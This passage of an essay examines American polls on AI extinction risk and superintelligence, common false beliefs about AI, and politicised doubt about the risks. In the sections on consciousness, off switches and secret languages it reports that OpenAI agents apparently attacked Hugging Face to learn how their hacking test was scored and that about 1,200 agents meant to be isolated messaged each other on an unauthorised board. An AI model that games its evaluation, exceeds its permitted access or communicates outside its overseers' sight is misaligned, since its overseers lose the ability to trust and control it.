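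People can also think extinction likely and still give the issue little weight. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. "Don't care" is too strong, because some of these people may expect extinction in the distant future or doubt that any politician could prevent it, and someone who can't pay the rent has good reason to name the cost of living first.

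| Pollster and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Single most likely cause of human extinction | 4% chose AI |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Up to three most likely causes of extinction | 16% included AI |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | How likely AI is to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% moderately likely or more |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
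| YouGov, March 2026 | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

### Sponsors, wording and answer options

Groups that campaign on AI also commission polls, and these are often the only ones with direct questions about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce extreme risks from technology, had a polling firm survey 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to the institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually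 all cognitive tasks, which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises a poll that described the subject to respondents before asking for their views. That is good practice, but the description told them that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Many do think so, but the description left out that others disagree. It also mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. Afterwards, 64 per cent wanted developers either to wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe and controllable or never to build it. Thirty per cent chose never, so a reader who saw only the title could easily overestimate support for a permanent ban.

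Respondents to this survey rated the potential extinction of humanity as a reason not to develop superhuman AI, on a scale from "very good" to "very bad". Sixty-six per cent called it a good reason but, oddly, 23 per cent called it a bad one. Some of the 23 per cent may have thought the danger imaginary. Others probably took "bad" to describe extinction itself, which is an easy mistake when rating reasons not to do something.

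The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that favours strong safety rules, has polled voters since 2023. In September 2023 it commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans. Vox reported that 63 per cent of voters in the survey wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, but cautioned that answers about a technology that doesn't exist yet are hard to interpret.

The institute's poll of 10 and 11 June 2026 shows very clearly how much the answer options matter. It asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proves that they would be safe. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives these results:

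- When the alternative was no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent chose no regulation.
- When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, 21 per cent chose the ban and 66 per cent chose the safety measures.

The same people answered both questions, which described the ban almost identically. A campaigner for a ban could accurately quote the 63 per cent, and an opponent the 21 per cent. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. In practice, this requirement is also a temporary ban, though on fewer systems. People had nothing to weigh it against in this question.

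In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute interprets the 63 per cent more as a rejection of having no rules than as a call for prohibition, and it published the full wording. The institute has a cause, but university polls also find large majorities for regulation. Quinnipiac found 86 per cent in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development.

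Sponsors seem to have more influence through the alternatives they choose. Fewer people reject a light-touch policy when the pollster gives a reason for it. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between mandatory safety measures and no regulation, only 8 per cent chose no regulation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) offered minimal regulation to promote innovation as the alternative to strict regulation, and 25 per cent chose it, while 59 per cent chose strict regulation.

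The answer format also affects the results. Texas Scorecard (2026) reported that 80 per cent of adults told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. At about the same time, YouGov (2026) let people tick as many feelings as they liked from a list, and only 47 per cent ticked "concerned", while 54 per cent ticked "cautious". Someone mildly uneasy would probably say "somewhat concerned" to Quinnipiac and "cautious" to YouGov.

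Polls sometimes produce different results even when their wording is nearly the same. Rethink Priorities estimated that 70 per cent of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth University had asked almost the same question three months earlier and found 55 per cent support. Differences in how the two organisations recruit and weight their samples may explain some of the gap.

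### Sixty-one per cent and sixty-three per cent

Between 23 and 27 October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely several predictions about AI were to come true. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) lists the results. Sixty-one per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI will keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", and 63 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control.

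Of every 100 respondents, 61 called the first statement likely and 63 called the second likely. These add up to 124, so at least 24 must have called both likely. The number who did could be as high as 61, and only the individual answers could narrow the range.

Both statements can be true, so these people did not necessarily contradict themselves. People fail to control many things that are no smarter than they are, including computer viruses and other people. The term "human intelligence" is also vague. YouGov (2026) found in July that 44 per cent of Americans thought AI was better than people at questions of fact, and 18 per cent thought it was worse. On creative questions, 25 per cent thought it was better and 37 per cent thought it was worse. Someone could expect that AI will never match human creativity but will still outwit anyone who tries to switch it off.

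Uncertainty is another explanation, since "somewhat likely" doesn't have to mean "more likely than not". A person with no idea what will happen might give each outcome a 50 per cent chance and call both somewhat likely, which would be consistent even if the two outcomes excluded each other. Such uncertainty would also be fairly sensible, given how much the experts disagree.

The third possibility is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Respondents also rated how likely it was that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can (64 per cent called this likely), help to solve problems like cancer and climate change (60 per cent) and destroy humanity (53 per cent). Majorities called all five statements likely, although some are hopeful, some are frightening and one is that AI will remain below human level. When Rethink Priorities asked in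 2023 how likely it was that AI would become more intelligent than people, 67 per cent thought it at least moderately likely. Two and a half years later, a majority thought it likely that AI would never surpass humans. Either people had become more doubtful as the technology advanced, or many were inclined to answer "likely" both times.

Pollsters could separate uncertainty from acquiescence by asking respondents for probabilities. An uncertain person might give a 50 per cent chance that AI will surpass human intelligence and a 50 per cent chance that it never will, which add up to 100. Someone who goes along with each statement might give both 70 per cent. Without such a test, uncertainty seems the best explanation for most of the overlap, and acquiescence for some of the rest. The evidence that respondents hold contradictory beliefs is weak.

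In the poll, 53 per cent of respondents said AI was likely to destroy humanity, almost twice the 27 per cent that Jain reported the following June. If some respondents were saying "likely" to everything, the 53 per cent is too high.

### Weakly held opinions and order effects

People usually answer a pollster even if they have never thought about the subject. Rethink Priorities calls such answers "pseudo-opinions", because people make them up on the spot and might not give them again. In YouGov's poll of August 2025, four in ten Americans said they understood the issues surrounding AI not very much or not at all, but most of them presumably still answered many questions about it.

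In a survey, the Future of Life Institute grouped respondents by how well they knew what AI can currently do, and asked everyone about six dangers of superhuman AI. Among the best informed, the share who called a danger a good reason not to develop it ranged from 66 to 79 per cent, with extinction the highest. Among the least informed, the share ranged only from 48 to 52 per cent, so many of them probably weren't distinguishing one danger from another.

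Another way to test how firmly people hold an opinion is to ask them again later. The Annenberg researchers calculated the correlation between people's answers in the spring and in the summer, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. For AI's expected impact on the country, the correlation was 0.64, almost as high as the 0.66 for a question about people's own behaviour, how often they had used AI in the past month. So opinions about AI in general are reasonably firm. Opinions about superintelligence may well be less firm, because people have no experience of it, but Annenberg did not ask about it.

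Weakly held opinions are especially open to order effects, where an earlier question or answer option influences a later answer. Fox News warns readers of its polls that question wording and order can influence results. As a precaution, pollsters often vary the order of the answer options from one respondent to the next, as Pew did when it asked whether AI would lead to more jobs or fewer.

Varying the options doesn't help if the earlier questions are alarming. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI after a series of questions that mentioned bioweapons, nuclear attacks and loss of control. Fifty-six per cent were more concerned, compared with 52 per cent in a Pew poll the same month. The two organisations offered different options to different groups of people, so the comparison is rough, but the earlier questions probably didn't have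 a large effect.

Pollsters can address weakly held opinions by informing people before asking them questions. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave respondents a briefing that explained some experts' fear that highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable, and then described what other experts think. Answers given after a briefing are better considered, but most people haven't read it, so the answers show what the public might think if everyone had.

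### Letting people use their own words

Acquiescence is much less of a problem with open-ended questions, which ask people what they think instead of giving them a statement to agree with. The polling firm Slingshot Strategies surveyed 1,087 American adults this way between 23 March and 3 April 2026. Respondents spoke their answers into a microphone, and the firm transcribed and sorted what they said.

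Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) first asked people how they felt about artificial intelligence. The largest group, 33 per cent, were concerned but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were lack of regulation, job losses, and the loss of truth through misinformation and faked videos. A few people remarked that even those who build AI don't seem to feel in control of it. Extinction was not among the most common worries, although Matt Shumer's essay had spread widely on X the month before. People may still have worried about extinction, but it probably wasn't the first thing they thought of.

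Open-ended questions can also reveal that someone has no opinion. When Slingshot asked about an incident in which Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, produced sexualised images of women and children, 13 per cent said they had never heard of it. Most of them would presumably have picked an answer if they had been given a list.

The method also has weaknesses. Someone has to decide which answers count as "concerned but mixed", and people willing to talk into a microphone may be unusually confident. Open-ended questions can also be leading. Slingshot quoted Musk's claim that AI is a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization" before asking whether people trusted him to manage the risk, so anyone who then mentioned human extinction was at least partly repeating the question. The answers to the plain opening question are more useful.

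### What a communicator can and cannot infer

These polls show that most American adults say they are worried about AI, and that most want companies to develop it more slowly. Very few want faster development, and only 5 per cent in the Future of Life Institute's survey wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Someone writing about the risks for Americans therefore doesn't need to start by persuading readers that AI is worth worrying about. They may need to explain how superintelligence relates to those worries, since many people are thinking about jobs, misinformation or misuse.

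The polls don't show how much people worry when nobody is asking. They also can't show what probability people give to extinction, because "concerned" and "somewhat likely" don't correspond to specific numbers. Android Central ran a headline saying that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. But many of the 53 per cent it was based on had called this only "somewhat likely", and majorities in the same poll called nearly everything they were asked about likely.

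Comparisons over time are reliable only when the same pollster repeats the same question, as Pew and Annenberg did. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. A campaigner who finds 41 per cent in one poll before a campaign and 73 per cent in a different poll afterwards can infer almost nothing about whether the campaign worked.

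Small differences between polls also deserve little attention. The margin of error covers only chance variation in who ends up in the sample, not bad wording or the people who never responded. AP-NORC (2026) reported a margin of 3.7 percentage points for its July 2026 poll, but the overall response rate was 7.4 per cent, and weighting can't guarantee that the people who answered think like those who didn't. AP-NORC removed some interviews because people had rushed or had given the same answer to every item in a grid, but plenty of respondents who do neither still pay little attention.

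A poll measures what people think about superintelligence and is not evidence about superintelligence itself. If 73 per cent of Americans are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, they could be right or wrong. The best way to avoid misleading people with a poll is to report the question together with the alternatives. For example, "Most voters want to ban more powerful AI" is a poor summary of the AI Policy Institute's June survey, in which 63 per cent preferred a temporary ban to no regulation but only 21 per cent preferred it to mandatory safety measures.

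## Which common beliefs are false, and where they come from

Most polls about AI measure opinions. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults some questions with correct answers. Mishra (2026) analysed the full results in *How do people think AI works?*. Eighty-six per cent of respondents knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. But when asked what a chatbot does with a question, 45 per cent thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21 per cent thought it follows a prewritten script, and 6 per cent thought a person writes each reply. Only 28 per cent chose the correct answer, that the chatbot guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Picking at random among the four options would have scored 25 per cent. Regular users of AI did no better than everyone else.

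The database answer is false, although it is a little closer to the truth now that many chatbots search the web before they reply. A third of respondents also thought that programmers had given the models explicit rules for writing, when developers train them on huge amounts of text. These mistakes could affect what people think about superintelligence. If programmers had written every rule, people could reasonably expect them to stay in control, and a machine that only looked things up could never exceed the knowledge of the people who filled the database. Nobody seems to have tested how many people reason this way.

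Some people describe chatbots in ways that make them sound more human than they are. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, which draws on interviews in the United States and India, reports that people had no clear vocabulary for what chatbots do, so they used words like "thinking" and "reading".

### "Nobody is trying to build AGI"

In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker wrote that he knew of no projects to build AGI. One reason he gave was that AGI would be "commercially dubious". But Google had paid £400 million for DeepMind in 2014, and Baum points out that DeepMind openly described itself as working on AGI. By 2026 several of the world's largest companies were announcing the same aim. It is still unclear whether AGI will ever make money, but investors are clearly willing to fund work on it.

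*A response from Steve Pinker to Salon’s hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), a post sympathetic to Pinker on the blog Why Evolution Is True, described his views on AI as differences of opinion, not misleading claims. That description fits most of the extract. For example, informed people still disagree about Pinker's arguments that intelligence is a collection of separate gadgets and that nobody can gain knowledge of the world just by running a program faster. The description doesn't fit his remark about projects, which anyone could have checked.

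Other parts of the extract were accurate in 2018 but are now out of date. Pinker wrote that self-driving cars were not ready for city streets, but they now drive on crowded ones. He also wrote that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the lab. Events in the summer of 2026 made that claim much harder to maintain, though they fell far short of a takeover.

### "It would have to be conscious, or hate us"

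Many sceptics argue that a machine without feelings can't want anything and therefore can't be a threat. Braga and Logan (2017), in *AI and the Singularity*, conclude from this that the idea of computers taking over the human race has no basis. A column in Scientific American similarly argued that if a computer "wants" to turn the world into paperclips, it must have emotions.

In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) replied to a version of this argument by Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine. A bulldozer with a shoe wedged against its throttle can wreck a city without feeling anything, and builders destroy ant colonies without hating ants. Hawking used the example of an anthill to make the same point.

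The belief that a machine must be conscious or malicious to be dangerous is false. Ordinary machines kill people by accident, and people can use a machine with no will of its own to do harm. Braga and Logan admit the second point when they ask what would happen if terrorists or a rogue state got control of a superintelligent computer. Whether a computer could be conscious is an open question, but people can worry about the danger without answering it.

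Pinker's own version is more careful. He and Torres both think that being intelligent doesn't imply having any particular goal. Pinker concludes that there is no reason to expect a superintelligent machine to want power, since people got their taste for domination from natural selection, while the machine would be designed by engineers. Torres concludes that there is no reason to expect it to want what people want either, so its designers would have to get its goals right, which is hard because human values are complicated. For instance, someone who tells a self-driving car only to reach the airport as fast as possible hasn't told it to avoid hitting pedestrians.

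Pinker replied that a system clever enough to rewire brains would be clever enough to work out what people meant. This doesn't fit well with his first argument, because understanding what someone wants is different from wanting to do it. His better answer is that engineers test a technology before they put it in charge of anything important. Whether they could reliably test a superintelligent system is an open question.

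The July break-in at Hugging Face gave people a real case to argue about. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how their hacking test was scored. We can accept that explanation without assuming the agents hated anyone or deciding whether they were conscious. We can also learn little from it about superintelligence, which would be a very different kind of system.

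### "We can always switch it off"

Pinker's example of switching off a dangerous machine is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which an astronaut disables with a screwdriver. By then HAL has killed everyone else on board, so the example is not very reassuring. The computer scientist Ramez Naam makes a more serious argument. He argues that an AI that designed a better chip would still need someone to manufacture it, which takes factories, energy, imported materials and time. On this view, a computer that people refused to help would be a "brain in a vat".

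People can switch off an AI system if they know what it is doing and control the computers it runs on, but either condition can fail. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, but the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then moved to contain them, so the incident is evidence that people can be slow to notice they have lost control but can also regain it.

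An off switch is therefore not always enough, even with today's AI. Nobody knows whether people could switch off a superintelligent system. Torres argues that such a system could act through any electronic device within reach, including laboratory equipment and satellites, and faster than people could respond. Naam's point about factories suggests that the physical world would slow it down. Nobody can test this, and the answer would depend partly on how much equipment people had already connected to the system.

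### "Chatbots are already superintelligent"

Today's chatbots are not superintelligent on the usual definition, which requires a system to be far ahead of people in nearly everything. Someone might call them superintelligent because they are better than most people at some things. *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a page on AI Myths, a website that debunks beliefs about AI, points out that a basic calculator would qualify if exceeding human ability at one task were enough.

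Progress in 2026 made the claim more tempting. The best AI models almost completely failed ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that people can solve, when it came out in March. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with memory features OpenAI had designed, and 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Solving puzzles that ordinary people can solve would not make Astra superintelligent either.

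The website AI Myths makes mistakes in the other direction. It states that "we only have narrow AI", meaning systems that are typically useless outside a single task. That description is reasonable for a program that plays Go but poor for a chatbot that can write software and translate a contract, though whether such chatbots amount to AGI is disputed. It also lists "superintelligence is coming soon" as a myth, while acknowledging that nobody can definitively refute the idea. Its best argument comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks that more brainpower doesn't automatically solve problems because a system meets more resistance from the world as it improves. His argument is a serious one, but the question is still open, so the opposing view isn't a myth.

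### "The experts agree that doom is near"

The belief that experts agree AI will soon destroy humanity is false, because they disagree widely about how great the danger is and when it might come. People could easily have formed this belief in September 2026, when a few insiders gave frightening estimates and news outlets around the world repeated them. The insiders did give those estimates, but each was one person's judgement.

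Pinker made the reverse claim in 2018, writing that most experts in artificial intelligence were not losing sleep over the subject. His claim has the same weakness, since he gave no numbers to support "most experts."

### Secret languages and a murderous drone

The story about the Facebook chatbots' secret language began with a real experiment. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (June 2017) explained without alarm that researchers had trained chatbots to negotiate with each other. The chatbots drifted away from normal English, so the researchers changed the model. A later article in the design magazine Co.Design reported that Facebook had decided to make the chatbots use plain English.

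By 31 July the story was that Facebook had rushed to shut the chatbots down. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reports that the Sun asked "Are machines taking over?" and that an Australian news programme called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency". The supposed language included sentences like "Balls have zero to me to me to me". In Sneha's *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own* (2017), a report for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, a Facebook researcher explained that the team had reprogrammed the chatbots, not shut them down.

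The story had some basis. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017) quotes the Co.Design article's writer, who thought the researchers probably did switch the chatbots off briefly to reprogram them. But the story gave the wrong reason. Facebook wanted chatbots that could talk to people, and these had become useless for that.

A similar scare followed in early 2026 over Moltbook, a social media platform for AI agents. Some news accounts suggested that the agents had asked for an encrypted channel where people could not watch them. A researcher who remembered the Facebook story found this very familiar (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*).

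Something like the 2017 story did later happen. METR's August report on the Hugging Face incident found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which the company had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Anyone who had concluded from the 2017 story that reports of AI systems communicating in secret are always false would have been wrong to dismiss this one.

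The false drone story of 2023 came from a well-placed source whom journalists quoted accurately. Tucker Hamilton, a colonel in the United States Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from destroying its targets. News outlets around the world reported it, and some headlines did not make clear that no real person had died. Hamilton then said he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment, and nobody had run the simulation. It is still reasonable to ask whether a badly designed military system could behave that way.

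### What people say when they reject the risk

False beliefs may be less important to public dismissal than this list suggests. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with that year's statement on extinction from AI, then sorted the reasons given by those who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
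| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| AI will stay under human control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm, often because it lacks feelings | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% |
| AI has no physical body | Under 1% (two people) |

The most common reason is largely a value judgement. The statement's wording also invited it by asking people to compare AI with nuclear war, and many replied that nuclear war was worse. The answer "not yet" was true in 2023 and would still be true of superintelligence today, but it isn't a reason to ignore a danger that might arrive later. A small minority gave answers about control that rested on plain mistakes, such as the belief that an AI can only do what someone programmed it to do.

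Rethink Priorities warned that some of these reasons might be rationalisations. The answers are also three years old and predate any attacks by AI agents. Even so, correcting every factual mistake on the list in 2023 would not have resolved most of the disagreement.

### Fiction, journalists and famous people

Baum suggests that science fiction, casual remarks by celebrities and the low profile of careful research may explain why misinformation about superintelligence is common.

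People most often blame fiction for false beliefs about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020) calls AI's overthrow of humanity a familiar trope and traces it from Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* to *The Matrix*. In the World Economic Forum's *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us* (2016), an AI researcher complained that Hollywood had taught people to imagine robots taking their orders to extremes. If AI worked that way, he wrote, a robot told to mop up a spill would not stop until it had dried up the oceans.

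Films probably encourage the belief that a dangerous machine must be angry, since an angry machine makes a better villain than an indifferent one. But fiction can also make people dismiss the subject, because anything that resembles a film is easy to call science fiction. Sceptics use fiction too. Besides HAL, Pinker cites a robot from the television comedy *Get Smart* that hears "Kill the light" and shoots the lamp, to argue that only a comedy robot would be so stupid. None of this shows how much films influence people's beliefs, and very few people in Rethink Priorities' study mentioned science fiction.

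Journalists mostly introduce errors by leaving things out, as they did with the Facebook chatbots. Intellectuals do this too. Elon Musk once tweeted that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes", but in Pinker's extract he called it "more dangerous than nukes". Omitting "potentially" turns a warning about what might happen into a claim that was probably false of any AI that existed at the time.

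Celebrities' influence doesn't depend on how much they know about the subject. Pinker is an expert on the human mind, so readers could easily have assumed he had looked into who was building AGI. His "as far as I know" was an honest qualification, but most people leave out qualifications when they repeat a claim.

### Whether AI companies would copy the tobacco industry

People can also spread false beliefs on purpose. In a second paper from 2018, Baum asked whether people might use doubt about superintelligence as a political tool. He called doubt politicised when people express it publicly for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. His main precedent was again the tobacco industry's strategy of making the science look unsettled, which fossil-fuel companies later copied. ExxonMobil ran publicity campaigns that cast doubt on climate change while its own scientists confirmed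 that it was happening.

Baum thought the strategy might work even better for superintelligence, for four reasons:

- The people who know most about the technology are often the people building it. It would be as if the experts on smoking and cancer were tobacco farmers.
- Many computer scientists already doubted that superintelligence was possible, so a company would not need to pay anyone to say so.
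- The uncertainty is very hard to remove, because nobody can study a machine that doesn't exist.
- Some of the companies involved, such as Facebook and Google, control much of what people read.

In 2018, Baum found only mild hints that doubt about superintelligence was being used as a political tool. Academics had sometimes played down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation, since inflated promises had led to funding cuts. Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had expressed doubts about the danger. But nobody was paying for advertising campaigns, and only two of the 45 AGI projects Baum had surveyed dismissed concerns about the risks. He thought companies might, but would not necessarily, politicise doubt if regulation threatened their profits. He added that politicised doubt would not always do harm, because the doubters might be right.

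The first large test came in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and accept liability for some catastrophic harms. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic won amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, while Musk, who owns an AI company, supported it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

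Parts of the campaign against the bill resembled the strategy Baum had described. Some opponents called catastrophic risks speculative, and some warned founders that they could go to prison if someone misused their models. The warning was misleading because the bill allowed perjury charges only against people who lied to the state about safety, and legislators removed even that provision before the final vote. But opponents spent much of their effort attacking the remedy. They argued that the bill would drive away start-ups and hurt freely available models, and OpenAI said that the federal government should make the rules instead. Unlike tobacco executives, who did not sign warnings about cancer, OpenAI's chief executive had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier.

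The industry later spent far more. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who favoured light regulation and oppose those who didn't. Meta set up its own funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger rules, so AI companies were funding both sides. Some of Leading the Future's advertisements had little to do with AI. In New York its advertisements attacked Alex Bores, who had sponsored a state law on AI safety, over his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities.

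Companies spent heavily once regulation became a real prospect, as Baum had thought possible, but much of their campaigning was not about whether superintelligence is dangerous. An advertisement about immigration, for example, can help defeat a politician who wants to regulate superintelligence, but it can't give anyone a false belief about it. Chow found that the groups behind the campaigns struggled to turn their spending into victories in the midterms.

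### The charge that superintelligence talk is itself misleading

Baum also noticed that a company might do the opposite and express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation. He compared this to greenwashing, in which polluters advertise themselves as caring about nature. Critics have since made a much broader accusation based on this idea. O'Shaughnessy (2023) aimed a version of it at policymakers in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*.

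*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay by O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, gives one of the fullest statements of this argument. The magazine Noema published it in December 2025. O'Sullivan argues that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are the ones building it, and that they gain from the warnings. A company that might be making humanity's last invention, he says, can justify an enormous valuation and present itself as the only safe guardian of the technology. He also argues that constant repetition makes superintelligence seem inevitable, so people stop asking whether anyone should build it, and that the talk draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

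As evidence, O'Sullivan points to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire him, employees threatened to leave, and the board members who had tried to restrain him resigned. He suggests that things would have gone differently if the company had put humanity's safety first. He also notes that since the mid-twentieth century, people have been predicting that human-level AI would arrive within a couple of decades. A date that close can justify investment, but nobody has to answer for the prediction until years later.

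The first premise is only partly true. O'Sullivan's own history of the idea runs from the mathematicians John von Neumann and I. J. Good in the 1950s and 1960s to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, none of whom was selling a chatbot. Jacob Coxon gave his warning in 2026 as he resigned. Some of the loudest campaigners want governments to prohibit the companies' main goal, so their warnings are unlikely to be marketing for those companies.

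The second premise is plausible, but it is about the companies' motives, and their warnings could be true whatever their motives are. Firms that sell burglar alarms profit from the fear of burglars, but burglars are real. O'Sullivan seems to accept this point, since he writes that his argument is not about whether superintelligence will arrive. His argument does give people a good reason not to take a company's word for how powerful or safe its products are.

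O'Sullivan's examples of captured policy are weaker. He complains that an American executive order on AI put its strongest obligations on the largest models, whose developers had to share technical information with the government and show that the models stayed within safety limits. President Trump had revoked that order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared. If talk of superintelligence is meant to protect the companies, it is also odd that it led to extra duties for them in particular. O'Sullivan could reply that large firms can afford to comply more easily than small rivals can, or that they prefer such duties to rules about workers and surveillance, but he would need to show that this is what happened.

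The belief that superintelligence is inevitable is the hardest to dismiss. Unlike a weather forecast, "We can't stop it" is a prediction about what people will choose, and someone who believes it has less reason to try. But many people who warn about superintelligence also reject inevitability, since they are asking for a halt.

Computer scientist Cal Newport wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in September 2026, during the alarm over the insiders' warnings. He says that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. In his view, the idea that AI will improve itself until it becomes superintelligent is a story that futurists have told since the 1960s, and it lets them avoid discussing technical details.

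Newport states as a fact that Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to build superintelligence. Nobody has a proven method for building it, but it doesn't follow that they can't, because engineers have sometimes built things before they understood them well. One of his readers objected that the best models had gone from scoring under 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 to solving it completely within the year. Another replied that such tests measure something much narrower than raw intelligence. Both have a point, and the question is unsettled. A third reader argued that superintelligence is impossible by any definition, but one of the definitions he tested required a machine that never makes mistakes, which is far more than most people mean by the word.

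Newport thinks the companies are unsafe because their belief in superintelligence makes them reckless. He blames that belief for the Hugging Face attack, which he compares to releasing a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will get through. He expects more damage of that kind, which he thinks ordinary safety precautions would prevent, but he does not expect extinction. He also points out that slowing down these companies would not stop AI research in general, since many successful AI systems have little to do with language models.

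The two critics disagree about whether the companies mean what they say. O'Sullivan thinks the talk is about profit. Newport accepts that OpenAI's plans to sell shares may have added pressure, but the more he talks to people connected with these companies, the more he thinks they sincerely believe what they say. Sincere believers and cynics could publish the same warning, so the warnings can't settle the matter. The companies' behavior when caution costs them a lot of money would be better evidence.

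## Stopping false claims before people believe them

Baum ranks prevention above correction because people often keep reasoning from a false claim after accepting that it is false. But prevention is harder to study. A psychologist can test a correction in a laboratory by telling volunteers a story and then withdrawing part of it. To test prevention, researchers have to follow claims through newsrooms, companies and parliaments, and what they learn from one case may not apply to the next. Prevention can also waste effort on claims that would never have spread. By late 2026, many people had already heard the common false claims about superintelligence, so it was too late to use prevention with them.

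### Educating prominent people

Baum's first strategy is to educate the scholars, journalists and celebrities who talk about superintelligence, so that they pass on accurate information. The idea comes from efforts to teach climate science to television weather forecasters. Forecasters are many people's main source of environmental science, but as a group they used to be more sceptical about global warming than most other earth scientists. AI researchers are in a similar position when journalists ask them about superintelligence.

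In a trial in Columbia, South Carolina, the forecaster Jim Gandy added short climate segments to his broadcasts. Zhao, Maibach and colleagues (2014), in *Climate Change Education through TV Weathercasts*, found that after a year his station's viewers understood climate change better than viewers of rival stations. Because viewers chose their own station, the trial only suggests that people learn from a well-informed forecaster. Gandy also already accepted climate science, so the trial can't show that a briefing would change a sceptical forecaster's mind.

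Prominent people are also busy and hard to reach. Baum thinks approaching those who have not made up their minds may be more productive than approaching those already spreading false claims. Forecasters could learn a large body of settled findings, but many of the important questions about superintelligence are open, so an AI company or a campaign group writing a briefing could easily present its own side as fact.

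### Making false claims costly

When prominent people won't change their minds, Baum suggests making sure that false claims damage their reputations. He cites Betsy McCaughey, an American politician and commentator. In the 1990s she won praise and a magazine award after falsely claiming that President Clinton's health plan would stop people from keeping their doctors. When she promoted the false claim that President Obama's plan would create "death panels", journalists criticised her heavily. Baum thinks the criticism probably reduced the spread of the claim. A great many Americans still believed it.

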